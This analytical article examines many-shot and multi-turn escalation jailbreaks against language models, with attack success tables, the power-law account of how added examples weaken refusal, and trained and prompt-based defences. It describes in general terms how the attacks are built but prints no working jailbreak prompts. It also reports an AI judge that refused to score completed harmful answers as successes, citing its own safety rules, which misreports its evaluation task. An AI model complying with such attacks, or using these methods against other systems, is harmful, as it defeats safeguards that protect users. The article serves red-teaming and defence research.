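# Many-shot and multi-turn jailbreaks as evidence that safety training is limited by length

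## What it would mean for safety training to be limited by length

Large language models write text one small piece at a time, choosing each piece based on everything before it. The companies that release them train them to refuse some requests, such as requests for help building a weapon. A *jailbreak* is an input that makes a model do what this training taught it to refuse. Two families of jailbreak work by putting other text before the harmful request. In many-shot jailbreaking, the attacker fills the prompt with many example questions and compliant answers. In gradual escalation, the attacker starts with a harmless question and moves toward the forbidden one over a few messages. Both often work on models that refuse the harmful request on its own.

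Researchers disagree about why models' refusals can fail in long exchanges. One proposal is that developers teach refusal mostly on short exchanges and that this training does not generalize to long ones. OpenAI made a similar point about ChatGPT in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), writing that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. OpenAI was discussing people in distress who talk to ChatGPT for a long time, and it gave no figures by conversation length. It is therefore unclear from this statement whether length itself causes the degradation or something that usually accompanies length.

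### How models learn to refuse

A developer builds a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) across an enormous body of text, and it acquires most of its abilities this way, from grammar to reading computer code. The developer then fine-tunes the model by further adjusting its weights on a smaller, more selective body of material. *Safety training* is the part of fine-tuning that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. Sometimes the developer shows the model such requests together with the answers it should give. Sometimes the model writes several answers, people or a second model score them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more probable. Both methods give the model a tendency to refuse inputs that resemble those in its training, rather than a list of forbidden subjects, and only testing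 can show how far that tendency extends.

Most safety training inputs are short, according to Salmani and Lewis (2026). They write in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* that most procedures train on single-prompt examples of harmful requests and give feedback on isolated replies. They base this on earlier literature and did not count any developer's data. If they are right, a long conversation would be a case of *distribution shift*, a difference between the inputs a model was trained on and those it receives in use.

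### Two ways for safety training to fail

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), the best-known account of why refusal breaks down, proposes competing objectives and mismatched generalization as two failure modes.

Competing objectives arise because training pushes a model to continue text in a probable way, follow instructions, and stay safe. An attacker can write a prompt that makes these goals conflict, so that refusing would mean disobeying a harmless-looking instruction or producing a continuation that rarely occurs in ordinary text. The model may then comply even if its safety training covered the request well. Wei and colleagues trace the problem to what the training optimizes. In the reward-based method behind OpenAI's early instruction-following models, the objective includes a penalty for drifting away from the pretrained model, so it builds in a trade-off between safety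 and probable text.

Mismatched generalization arises because pretraining covers a much wider range of inputs than safety training. Wei and colleagues illustrate it with Base64, which encodes data as ordinary characters. Large models learn to read Base64 during pretraining, but safety training probably contains no harmful requests in that form. A model can therefore understand a harmful request in Base64 without having learned to refuse it.

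The claim that safety training is limited by length extends the Base64 argument to very long contexts. During 2023, the longest context windows grew from around 4,000 tokens, the length of a long essay, to as many as ten million. If developers extended the context window but kept the safety examples short, then models can process long inputs without having learned to refuse harmful requests in them. Wei and colleagues list a prompt made of many unrelated requests in a row among the inputs that safety training doesn't cover, and they left open how effective multi-round attacks are. They also argued that scale would not help, since a more capable model has more abilities for safety training to cover.

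The analogy depends on two conditions, and both can fail. First, the model's other abilities must survive at length. If the model can no longer follow the text, its failure to refuse doesn't show that safety training generalizes worse than its other abilities. Second, length must be what makes the input unfamiliar. A short dialogue that divides a harmful task into innocent-looking questions may also lie outside the safety data, for reasons unrelated to its number of tokens. Showing that refusal fails on unfamiliar input therefore doesn't show that length made the input unfamiliar.

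The two-mode account also remains unsettled. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) treats it as a prominent hypothesis about failures that the field still understands poorly. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) describes mismatched generalization as overfitting, in which a safety mechanism trained on limited data becomes tied to the patterns in that data.

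### Three things that go by the name of length

A model's *context* is all the text it reads before it answers, including any standing instructions, the user's earlier messages and its own earlier replies. One can measure the context's length in tokens, in *turns* (one user message and the model's reply) or, when the prompt contains worked examples, in *shots* (one example question and answer).

The numbers of shots, turns and tokens in a prompt can vary separately. A single turn can contain five hundred shots, while five turns of ordinary chat may total only two or three thousand tokens. In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) separated shots from tokens by preparing sets of 128, 512 and 2,048 question-and-answer pairs that each fill a context of 128,000 tokens. The examples therefore average about a thousand tokens in the smallest set and about sixty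 in the largest.

It is harder to separate the effects of different factors in conversations because, as Salmani and Lewis point out, depth, the number of user messages and the number of the model's own previous replies all grow together. Their "depth" counts each message from either side after the opening prompt, so depth 11 means six replies from the model and depth 101 means fifty-one.

No single unit of length fits both families of attack. Many-shot prompts put many tokens in one turn, while gradual escalation uses few tokens over several turns. If length explains both, then either safety training covered too narrow a range of both token counts and turn counts, or a couple of thousand tokens already exceeds what it covered. The second is possible if the training prompts were a sentence or two long, but it needs separate evidence.

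### Measuring refusal, and how the measurement goes wrong

Studies of jailbreaks report an *attack success rate*, the share of harmful requests on which an attack obtains a harmful answer. A much-used yardstick is the collection of 510 harmful behaviours, 400 of them text only, that Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, assembled to make such figures comparable. For a behaviour y, an attack method g and a model f, they define the rate as

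ASR(y, g, f) = (1/N) · Σ c(f_T(x_i), y)

where x_1 to x_N are the prompts that the attack produces, f_T(x_i) is the model's answer cut off at T tokens, and c is a judge that returns 1 if the answer exhibits the behaviour and 0 if it does not. An answer counts as a success when the model clearly tries to do the harmful thing, even if it does it badly. Code that would not run still counts. Mazeika and colleagues chose this rule so that a weak model would not look safe merely because it is incompetent.

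A low attack success rate on such a benchmark shows that a model refuses the attacks in the test, and in the early benchmarks these were nearly all single prompts. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han et al., 2024) criticises evaluations of defences for this reason. That criticism is separate from the claim that training data are short, because developers could in principle train on long dialogues and test on single prompts, or do the reverse.

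The judge c is usually another language model, and its mistakes distort the attack success rate. Marking a harmless answer as harmful raises the rate, and missing a harmful one lowers it. Mazeika and colleagues identify several kinds of answer that judges can misclassify: those that open with a refusal and then comply, harmless paragraphs on no particular topic, and harmful text that answers a different request. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) tested judges on 596 answers that people had already labelled. A purpose-built classifier caught 97% of the harmful answers but flagged too many harmless ones, while three general chat models used as judges caught between 6% and 65% of the harmful ones. The same answers can therefore yield quite different success rates depending on the judge. In *Great, Now Write an Article About That*, Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024) report that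 their GPT-4 judge sometimes acknowledged that an answer had completed the harmful task but declined to mark it as a success, on the ground that doing so would violate its own safety rules.

Errors of this kind can change the shape of a curve as well as shift it. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives a false-positive rate of 2.3% and a miss rate of 23.6% for its automated judging. If those rates held everywhere, a true success rate of 10% would be measured as just under 10%, and a true rate of 60% as about 47%, so a steep rise would look gentler than it is. But the rates may not hold everywhere, because a judge that reads the whole conversation has a longer and more hostile text to assess as the conversation goes on. Salmani and Lewis concede that this could influence its verdicts. Part of the change measured in a study of length could therefore come from the judge.

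### Five explanations and four tests

Suppose that refusal does weaken, by a sound measurement, as something in front of the request grows. At least five explanations are available.

According to the *length explanation*, refusal weakens because contexts are longer than those in safety training, regardless of their content. A hundred pages about cooking would therefore weaken refusal as much as a hundred pages about crime.

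The *context-learning explanation* attributes these jailbreaks to what the context contains. Language models can pick up a task or pattern from examples in the prompt with no change to their weights, an ability called *in-context learning*. On this account, a context full of compliant answers makes another one more likely. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* links that attack to in-context learning in general. Russinovich and colleagues give a related account of gradual escalation, in which the model tends to follow patterns and attend to recent text, especially text it wrote itself. In gradual escalation, the attacker need not supply any examples because the model's own earlier concessions serve as examples.

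Russinovich and colleagues also stress that each of their messages looks benign. This fits the *spread-intent explanation*, in which refusal fails because the harm is divided over messages that would not alarm a reader individually. The problem also occurs outside attacks. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes updates meant to catch risk that emerges over time through subtle or evolving cues.

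On the *search-budget explanation*, the attack succeeds because the attacker adapts and has more attempts, and the conversation's form contributes nothing. *MT-JailBench* (2026) lists three possible reasons why one multi-turn method beats another: better prompts, a better policy for steering the exchange, or a larger search budget. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. An attack that works one time in twenty will therefore work on 64% of requests with twenty tries at each. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who learns from each refusal may do better.

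Last, the model may get worse at everything in long contexts, including refusal. This *general long-context decline* resembles the length explanation but has a different remedy. Developers need to extend the safety training to longer contexts if only refusal fails, but if reading comprehension fails too, the safety training may already cover at least as wide a range of lengths as the rest of the training.

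Experimenters have four main ways to tell these apart. They can pad a context with harmless text before asking the harmful question, as Kim and colleagues did. They can condense a multi-turn jailbreak into one prompt, which Li and colleagues suggested and *M2S* (2025) took up. They can give every attacker the same number of attempts. Or they can add longer dialogues to safety training, as *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) did, and see whether the model refuses more reliably.

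| Explanation | Harmless padding before the request | Conversation condensed into one prompt | Equal numbers of attempts | Longer dialogues in safety training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Attack success rises with the amount of padding | Success falls if the prompt is much shorter, or if turns are the unit that matters | Gap between long and short attacks stays | Success falls at the lengths now covered, whatever the content |
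| Context-learning | No change with plain prose; a possible rise if the padding is a series of answered questions | Success holds if the prompt keeps the compliant examples or replies | Gap stays | Success falls only if the dialogues teach refusal after compliant examples |
| Spread-intent | No change | Success falls, since the parts now stand side by side | Gap stays | Success falls only if the dialogues divide harm over messages |
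| Search-budget | No change | Success holds, if the attacker has already found a conversation that works | Gap closes | Success falls for old attacks and recovers when attackers search again |
| General long-context decline | Success rises, and scores on ordinary tasks drop as well | Success falls if the prompt has far fewer tokens | Gap stays where contexts are long | Success falls only as far as ordinary long-context performance improves |

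The experiments can't be as clear-cut as the table. Padding changes the number of tokens but not the number of turns, so a null result would count against length in tokens but would not test length in turns. A positive result cannot separate the length explanation from a general decline in performance unless the experimenters also test ordinary tasks at the same lengths.

Condensing a conversation into a single prompt introduces selection bias, because researchers usually condense conversations that have already succeeded. The prompt benefits from the attacker's search, which makes a high success rate hard to interpret. The condensed prompt may also leave the harmful request in scattered pieces, in which case the spread-intent explanation no longer predicts a lower success rate.

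Comparing attacks at an equal number of attempts requires deciding what an attempt is. A ten-turn conversation is one attempt if we count conversations and ten if we count queries to the model. Counting conversations also misses the extra tries when an attacker rewords a refused message and carries on. If safety training is limited by length, the natural remedy is to train on longer dialogues. But the success of that training would be weak evidence by itself, because safety dialogues with many turns usually differ from single prompts in content too. A fair test would include a control group of equally long dialogues in which one plain message contains the harm.

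The five explanations are compatible. Late in a persistent conversation, the context is long and contains the model's earlier concessions, the latest message may be too vague to look harmful on its own, and the attacker may have tried dozens of phrasings. Each of these could contribute, in proportions that vary with the attack and the model. They may also interact. For example, a run of compliant examples might sway a model more easily at lengths where it had little safety training. An experiment that confirms one explanation therefore does not refute the others unless it holds their causes fixed.

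## Many-shot jailbreaking and its power law

By 2023 researchers knew that a few examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests could weaken a model's refusals. Once context windows had grown, Anthropic tried hundreds of examples and presented the results at NeurIPS in 2024. Later studies of the attack have used Anthropic's measurements and formula.

### The attack and its results

The examples form an invented dialogue between a user and an assistant, which the attacker sends as a single message with the real question at the end. In its plain form, the attack needs API access, because chat products don't let users insert made-up assistant replies. To get enough examples, Anthropic's researchers generated them with a model trained to follow instructions but not to be harmless, then shuffled them.

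Anthropic tested the attack on three kinds of task. The first used questions that break the usage policies of the large AI companies. The second used a yes/no personality questionnaire, where the undesired answer is the one a psychopath or a narcissist would give. The third used harmless questions, but the examples showed the assistant replying with insults, so a successful attack made the model insult the user. Claude 2.0, Anthropic's own model, was the main target. The researchers also used it to judge the answers, with about a dozen hand-labelled answers as a guide, and its judgments matched human labels on about 98% of 2,000 test cases.

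These are the shares of policy-breaking questions that Claude 2.0 answered harmfully:

| Examples in the prompt | Violence and hate | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 64 | 13.7% | 36.7% | 33.2% | 31.3% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

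Anthropic summarizes the attack as failing entirely with 5 examples and working consistently with 256. That fits the results for policy-breaking questions but oversimplifies those for insults, where the attack passed a 50% success rate at about 8 examples and 90% at 256. The number of examples an attacker needs depends heavily on how strongly the model initially resists the behaviour.

The longest prompts on the policy-breaking questions ran to almost 70,000 tokens, and the overall success rate was still rising at that length. The rate for discrimination, however, rose only three percentage points between 128 and 205 examples, which could be a slowdown or noise.

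The researchers also gave the personality questionnaire to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 (70B) and Mistral 7B. About 128 examples were enough to make all four give the undesired answers almost every time. The researchers left out Google's models because Google did not expose the probabilities they needed.

A separate group within the same team repeated the attack with its own code on the 200 standard behaviours in HarmBench. With 128 examples, the attack succeeded on 31% of them against Claude 2.0. The best of the other attacks that HarmBench had run on Claude 2.0 without access to its internals reached 2%. Combining the many-shot prompt with other jailbreaks raised the success rate to around 40%. The replication is a useful check because it used a different judge and a public set of requests, but it is not independent in the usual sense, since both groups belonged to the same team.

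### The power law

Success rates reveal little when they are close to zero. A model that complies once in ten thousand attempts and one that complies once in a million will probably both score 0% on a few hundred questions. Anthropic therefore also measured the *negative log-likelihood* (NLL) of a harmful answer, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to that answer. The NLL is 0 at a probability of 100%, 0.69 at 50%, and 4.6 at 1%, so a lower NLL means the harmful answer is more likely.

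Averaged over many questions, the NLL followed a simple curve:

NLL(n) = C · n^(−α) + K

Here n is the number of examples in the prompt. C sets how high the curve starts, so a model that strongly resists the behaviour has a large C. The exponent α sets how fast that resistance falls as the attacker adds examples. K is a floor that the curve approaches as n grows. The harmful answer's typical probability therefore never rises above e^(−K), which is about 50% for K = 0.69. If K is 0, that answer becomes almost certain given enough examples.

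When K = 0, taking logarithms of the formula gives log NLL = log C − α log n, which is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Its *intercept*, the height at n = 1, is log C, and its slope is −α.

Suppose a model must answer yes or no and "yes" is the harmful answer. Take the invented values K = 0, C = 8 and α = 0.5. After 64 examples the NLL is 8/√64 = 1, so the probability of "yes" is e^(−1), or about 37%. A developer might then improve the model by either doubling C or halving α.

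| Examples | C = 8, α = 0.5 | C doubled to 16 | α halved to 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | NLL 2 (14%) | NLL 4 (2%) | NLL 4 (2%) |
| 64 | NLL 1 (37%) | NLL 2 (14%) | NLL 2.8 (6%) |
| 256 | NLL 0.5 (61%) | NLL 1 (37%) | NLL 2 (14%) |
| 1,024 | NLL 0.25 (78%) | NLL 0.5 (61%) | NLL 1.4 (24%) |
| 4,096 | NLL 0.13 (88%) | NLL 0.25 (78%) | NLL 1 (37%) |

Doubling C and halving α work equally well at 16 examples, but halving α works better beyond that. Doubling C moves the point where the NLL reaches 1 from 64 examples to 256, while halving α moves it to 4,096. In general, the NLL falls to a target t after n = (C/t)^(1/α) examples. Doubling C multiplies n by 2^(1/α), which is 4 here, while halving α squares it. A larger C therefore delays the attack, but a developer who later extends the context window may lose all of that protection. A smaller α protects the model over a much wider range of example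 counts, and at α = 0 the examples would have no effect.

The formula is an empirical fit, and it fails at n = 0, where it gives an infinite NLL even though a model shown no examples still assigns a harmful answer some small probability. Anthropic also tested a modified version, C · (1 + n/n_c)^(−α) + K, which stays finite at zero and fits the data better when there are few examples. Some improvement was to be expected, because this version has one more adjustable parameter.

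### Why a low NLL is not a high success rate

NLL converts easily into the probability of a harmful answer when the answer is yes or no, but not when it is long, as most harmful answers are. The NLL of a paragraph is the sum of the NLLs of its tokens, so it measures the probability of that exact paragraph. In Anthropic's data on policy-breaking questions, the values were in the hundreds, and an NLL of 400 corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 10^174. With 64 examples, Claude 2.0 still gave harmful answers to between 14% and 37% of the questions, because there are countless ways to write one.

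The success rate counts every harmful answer that a judge recognises, while NLL tracks the probability of only one. The two should usually move in the same direction, since a context that makes one harmful answer more likely probably makes similar ones more likely too. But a given fall in NLL doesn't correspond to a fixed rise in the success rate. Even for yes/no questions, the same average NLL can correspond to different success rates. An average NLL of 1 could mean that every question has a 37% chance of a harmful answer, or that half have an NLL close to 0 and half have an NLL of 2, in which case the average chance is 57%.

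NLL is therefore a good measure of how fast the context affects a model, but a poor measure of how dangerous a given prompt is. The claimed power law applies to NLL, whereas the success rates in the table above follow an S-shaped curve, barely changing up to 8 examples and changing most between 16 and 128.

### What moves the curve

Anthropic tested whether several variations changed the power law's intercept or its slope, and the results are better evidence of why the attack works than the headline success rates are.

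The team first changed the speaker labels in the invented dialogue by swapping the user's and assistant's, translating them, or replacing them with "question" and "answer". On the insult task, this changed the intercept but left the slope almost unchanged. The altered prompts seemed to work somewhat better than the standard one, and the researchers suggest this is because the new labels did not look like anything in the safety training. If so, this is a case of mismatched generalization unrelated to length.

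The researchers also examined the model's internal activations when unrelated words replaced the user and assistant labels. Over the first few examples, the model's representations of those words came to resemble its representations of the real labels, as the model inferred the format from the dialogue itself.

Anthropic also tested whether examples from other topics could jailbreak a model on questions about deception. Examples drawn only from the discrimination category failed, but examples drawn from every category except deception worked about as well as examples about deception. For questions in most other categories, diverse off-topic examples were less effective than on-topic ones but still became more effective as their number rose. This matters for misuse because an attacker who wants dangerous knowledge usually can't supply examples of it. The results also show that a long series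 of harmful answers can fail if the answers are too much alike.

Harmless tasks followed the same kind of curve. The researchers gave a model increasing numbers of worked examples from six ordinary question sets, covering logic, trivia, common sense and other topics, and the NLL of the correct answer again fell as a power law. The model was the base model for Claude 2.0, before any safety training. The power law therefore appears even where there is no refusal to overcome, which is the best evidence in the study that many-shot jailbreaking is in-context learning applied to an unwanted pattern. The evidence is still indirect, because different processes can follow curves of the same shape, and power laws with adjustable floors fit many kinds of data.

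In tests on versions of Claude 2.0 of different sizes, larger models had larger exponents and needed fewer examples to reach a given probability of a harmful answer. If that holds generally, the attack becomes more effective as models get larger. But the study's appendix also tested an older family of models of up to 52 billion parameters. On a test of truthfulness and a set of school mathematics problems, the power law that best fit their results had the same exponent at every size, and only the intercept changed. That fit failed on the psychopathy questions. Larger models usually seem to learn more from a prompt, but the study did not settle whether they also learn faster from each additional example.

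### Why examples would have this effect

The usual explanation for in-context learning starts from *attention heads*, the components of a language model that gather information from earlier in the text. An *induction head* finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it, so after "A B … A" it makes "B" more likely. These heads can continue patterns that never appeared in the model's training, such as a long run of harmful questions followed by compliant answers.

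Anthropic built a toy model to see whether such a mechanism would produce a power law. The argument runs as follows:

1. The early layers summarise each example as a vector, v₁ for the first example, v₂ for the second and so on.
2. One attention head takes the plain average of these vectors, h = (v₁ + … + vₙ)/n.
3. The rest of the model looks only at h and the final question, and complies with some probability f(h).

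As n grows, h approaches v, the average over all possible examples, with a random error of typical size 1/√n. When f is expanded around v, the term proportional to the error averages to zero because positive and negative errors cancel on average. The next term is proportional to the squared error, which averages to a constant divided by n. The expected success rate therefore approaches its limit f(v) at the rate 1/n, a power law with exponent 1.

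The toy model doesn't explain why larger versions of Claude 2.0 had larger exponents, because its exponent is 1 at every model size, apart from some special cases. It also describes how the average settles down, which need not be a steady increase in compliance. The researchers left testing whether real models use this mechanism for future work.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, studied Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They put between 1 and 16 harmful examples before a fixed harmful question and recorded each model's representation of the question at its final token. They then projected these representations onto two axes fitted to ordinary harmful and harmless prompts. With one example, the question sat among the harmful prompts. It moved closer to the harmless prompts with 2, 4 and 8 examples, and was fully among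 them with 16. This suggests that the examples make the model represent the question as less harmful, in addition to making a compliant answer a more natural continuation.

Chen and colleagues interpret the drift as a temporary version of fine-tuning, in which reading an example shifts the model's computation roughly as one training step on it would. The drift itself is better supported than this interpretation. In their approximate formula, the total shift is proportional to the average of the examples' individual effects, which doesn't grow just because there are more examples. The formula can therefore explain the direction of the drift but not why it continues as examples are added.

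### The argument that a long enough prompt always works

A year before the many-shot study, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues argued on theoretical grounds in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023) that attacks of this kind must exist. They treat a language model as a mixture of a well-behaved writer and a badly behaved one. Before any prompt, the bad writer has weight w and the good writer has the rest. Safety training makes w small, but unless w is exactly zero, there is a prompt that brings the bad behaviour back.

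The reasoning is Bayesian. That is, it assumes that the model treats its context as evidence about which writer it is imitating and updates the weights by Bayes' rule:

odds of the bad writer after the text = (w / (1 − w)) × (probability of the text under the bad writer / probability of the text under the good writer)

Suppose the prompt is made of sentences that the bad writer would plausibly produce and the good writer would not. Each sentence then adds a roughly constant amount to the log odds in favor of the bad writer. Wolf and colleagues call the least such amount β, and it measures how easy the two writers are to tell apart. The log odds start about log(1/w) below zero, so the prompt needs about log(1/w)/β sentences to overcome this. The full theorem adds small terms for how closely the model should match the bad writer.

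Because of the logarithm, safety training adds little to the length of prompt needed to bring out bad behaviour. Making the behaviour a million times less likely adds only about 14 to log(1/w). For the Llama models they examined, Wolf and colleagues estimate log(1/w) at 18 to 30 and β at 5 to 20, which gives a prompt of about one to six sentences. In an experiment with Llama 2 13B chat, the fitted values predicted about three sentences, and the model's behaviour changed at around that length. The experiment tested agreeableness, a personality trait, rather than responses to requests for dangerous information. It also needed a stand-in for the bad writer, a copy of the model fine-tuned on disagreeable statements.

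The theorem covers any behaviour to which the model gives a positive weight, and it holds if the assumptions do. There are three that a critic might reject:

- The model has to update like a Bayesian over its whole context. Language models do this approximately at best.
- The good and bad writers have to stay distinguishable, so that sentence number 200 still adds evidence as sentence number 2 did. Wolf and colleagues show that a weaker version, in which the evidence per sentence shrinks slowly, is enough.
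- The weight w must be above zero. Any model that gives every possible text some probability meets this condition trivially, but the amount of text needed could still exceed the context window.

The many-shot results agree with the broad prediction but not with its details. Claude 2.0 needed dozens or hundreds of examples, each much longer than a sentence. And if every example added the same amount of evidence, the remaining NLL should shrink exponentially once the evidence had overcome the handicap, but a power law shrinks much more slowly. One possible explanation is that the examples repeat each other, so each adds less evidence than the one before. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026), a Bayesian account of the same attack on models that also take images, includes a term for this kind of overlap. In that account, harmful examples from many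 different categories overlap less and so add more evidence, which would help explain why Anthropic's diverse off-topic examples worked and the narrow ones did not.

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) tested the Bayesian idea against the power law in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*. They derived a formula for how the probability of the next example should rise with the number of examples seen, including a coefficient for how efficiently the model uses each one. They trained small models from scratch on artificial data and fitted both formulas to the results. Over the whole curve, the formulas fitted about equally well, with average errors of 2.8% for the Bayesian formula and 2.7% for the power law. When they were fitted to only the first 5% of each curve and used to predict the rest, the error was 4.9% for the Bayesian formula and 6.2% for the power law. Since two quite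 different formulas describe the same curves almost equally well, a good power-law fit is weak evidence for any particular mechanism.

Arora and colleagues' formula also separates the probability the model assigns to a behaviour before seeing any examples from how well it has learned the behaviour, either of which safety training might change. Comparing the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B, they find that safety training lowers the prior probability of harmful behaviour but does not make it harder to learn from examples. Anthropic likewise found that ordinary safety training raised the intercept but did not change the exponent.

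Wolf and colleagues' theorem is a formal version of the context-learning explanation rather than support for the length explanation. In the theorem, the probability of bad behaviour increases with the length of the prompt, but only when the added text is typical of the bad writer. A neutral page is about equally likely under either writer, so it barely changes the odds of bad behaviour, and text typical of the well-behaved writer lowers them. The same paper's theorem for conversations uses this. If a user starts with a prompt that is too short, the model refuses, the refusal becomes part of the context, and the user then needs additional text to outweigh it. In this theory, a long conversation full of refusals protects the model.

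### Replications on other models

Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, repeated the experiment on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an openly available chat model, with up to 48 examples, and again found a power-law relationship. They also had two stronger models judge the answers to 100 test questions from each of four sets. The table below gives the share judged inappropriate, averaged over the two judges.

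| Question set | No examples | 4 examples | Longest prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, first set | 6.5% | 5.5% | 45% |
| Harmful requests, second set | 1% | 6.5% | 29% |
| Harmful requests, third set | 1.5% | 3% | 21.5% |
| Insults | 2% | 42% | 96.5% |

The longest prompts had 48 examples, or 28 for the third set. As Anthropic saw with Claude 2.0, the model produced insults after a handful of examples but resisted harmful requests for much longer. Panickssery also co-wrote the Anthropic study, so the replication is not fully independent, though the model comes from a different company and anyone can download it to check the results. Unlike in the Anthropic study, fine-tuning also flattened the slope.

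Pernisi, Hovy and Röttger (2024), in *Compromesso! Italian Many-Shot Jailbreaks Undermine the Safety of Large Language Models*, tested six small open models in Italian, using 418 unsafe questions with compliant answers. The average share of unsafe responses rose from 68% with one example to 84% with 32. Adding examples lowered the negative log-likelihood of unsafe answers in every model, with clear diminishing returns. This pattern is consistent with a power law, although the researchers did not fit one.

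This test is weakened by the models' high failure rate with just one example, which was 68%, compared with at most 1% for Claude 2.0. The study has no condition without examples, so its results can't show how much of the 68% came from the single example and how much from safety training that worked badly in Italian. The two Qwen models, which their developer designed to be multilingual, had lower failure rates at the start and steeper increases.

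The smallest model, Gemma 2B, became less unsafe at 32 examples, but Pernisi and colleagues read its answers and found that many were nonsense, which the judge had marked as safe. The general decline in performance over long contexts lowered the measured success rate here, because a model that can no longer follow its prompt can't follow the attacker's pattern either. When a success rate stops rising in a very long context, the model may have started resisting the attack again, or it may just have become incoherent.

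### Examples and tokens grow together

All of these studies lengthen the prompt by adding examples, so none of them can say directly which of the two does the work. The power law doesn't help. Suppose that each example is about ℓ tokens long, so that a prompt of T tokens contains n = T/ℓ examples. Substituting this into the formula gives

C · n^(−α) + K = (C · ℓ^α) · T^(−α) + K

This power law in tokens has the same exponent as the one in examples and differs only in its intercept. Length therefore fits the whole curve, including the rise up to 70,000 tokens, as well as the number of examples does. Only experiments that vary length and the number of examples separately can distinguish the two explanations.

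Some of the evidence counts against length as the whole explanation. In the topic experiment, narrow and diverse prompts with the same number of examples produced very different results, which should not happen if refusal weakens with length regardless of content. Several failures also occurred in short contexts. Llama 2 could read at most 4,096 tokens, and it still gave the psychopath's answers almost every time. In Ackerman and Panickssery's data, the insult examples average at most about 125 tokens, since 65 of them fit into a context of 8,192. Four examples, or about 500 tokens, raised the rate of insults from 2% to 42%. That is roughly a page of text, and safety training presumably covered text of that length.

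These cases are also the easiest, since the models did not resist insults and personality questions very strongly. Claude 2.0, by contrast, needed tens of thousands of tokens before it answered most of the questions about deception. Length might still matter there, for instance if each example has more effect at context lengths where the model had seen few refusals. The many-shot study is consistent with that, but equally consistent with length only making room for more examples.

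## Attempts to remove the effect of many examples

Researchers have tried to stop many-shot jailbreaking by retraining models, changing the prompt before the model reads it, and letting the model reason longer before it answers. Their results are also evidence about why the attack works. If refusal fails because safety training used only short contexts, training on longer ones should restore it, and the effect should weaken in contexts longer than any used in training.

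### Training on attacks of up to ten examples

Anthropic first checked whether ordinary fine-tuning weakens the attack. The researchers measured the power law at several points while training models on everyday dialogues, once with example answers and once with *reinforcement learning*, which uses scored answers. In both cases the intercept rose but the exponent did not fall. Harmful answers became less likely when the prompt contained few examples, but each added example raised their likelihood as fast as before. The floor K also changed little.

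Part of that rise could have been an artefact, because reinforcement learning tends to make a model's choices less random, which lowers the probability of any unusual answer, harmful or not. To test this, the researchers recomputed the curve for the insult task at several *temperatures*, which control how random a model's choices are. The best temperature lowered the intercept only a little compared with its rise during training, so reduced randomness explains at most a small part of the rise.

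They then trained a model on the attack itself. In this dataset, the example questions, the example answers and the final question could each be harmful or harmless, which gives eight combinations, and the model was always trained to give a harmless answer to the final question. The training prompts contained 1 to 10 examples, and the test prompts contained 1 to 30.

The intercept rose again, and the exponent stayed largely the same. But when the examples in the prompt showed good behaviour, the exponent fell to about zero. These examples no longer made good answers more likely, presumably because training had already taught the model to give them.

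Reinforcement learning gave a similar result. The researchers trained a smaller Claude 2.0 model, replacing the usual harmful prompts in its training mix with many-shot attacks of up to 10 examples. A second model gave harmful answers low scores. The intercept rose but the exponent did not change, even when attacks made up half of the training prompts.

The supervised experiment trained a model on short attacks and tested it on longer ones. If the length explanation is right, the model should resist up to about 10 examples and lose that resistance at some greater length, so the curve should start flat and then bend downward. If the context-learning explanation is right, added examples should keep making the model more compliant at every length. Anthropic reports a single, roughly unchanged exponent for the whole range, which fits the second prediction better. The examples seem to have kept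 their influence even at lengths the training covered. But Anthropic gives no separate slopes for prompts above and below 10 examples, and a bend would be hard to see in a range that ends at 30.

The experiment can't show what training on hundreds of examples would do. On short prompts, a higher intercept and a smaller exponent can have the same effect. In the worked example above, doubling C and halving α gave identical results at 16 examples and diverged beyond that. A model trained on 10 examples or fewer can therefore meet its training objective by raising the intercept alone, with no pressure to reduce the exponent. Training on attacks with 200 examples would penalize a model that had only raised its intercept.

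The prompts in the training experiment were also short. Anthropic's 205-example attacks were almost 70,000 tokens long, or roughly 340 tokens per example. If the examples in the training experiment were about as long, the training prompts had up to about 3,400 tokens and the test prompts up to about 10,000. Anthropic leaves open whether a qualitatively different kind of fine-tuning would work better.

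A higher intercept still has practical value because the attack then needs more examples to succeed, and Anthropic notes that this might be enough to protect a model with a limited context window. However, adding a second jailbreak to each example can lower the intercept again.

### Refusals and warnings in the prompt

A company that runs a model can also add text to the user's message before the model reads it. Anthropic tried two additions on Claude 2.0, using 256 harmful questions and attacks of 8 to 205 examples. The first was a set of 20 harmful questions with refusals, placed before the attack. The second was a paragraph before the attack warning the model of a possible trick, plus a one-line reminder after the final question.

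| Defence | Success rate of the 205-example attack |
|---|---|
| None | 61% |
| 20 refusals before the attack | 54% |
| Warnings before and after the attack | 2% |

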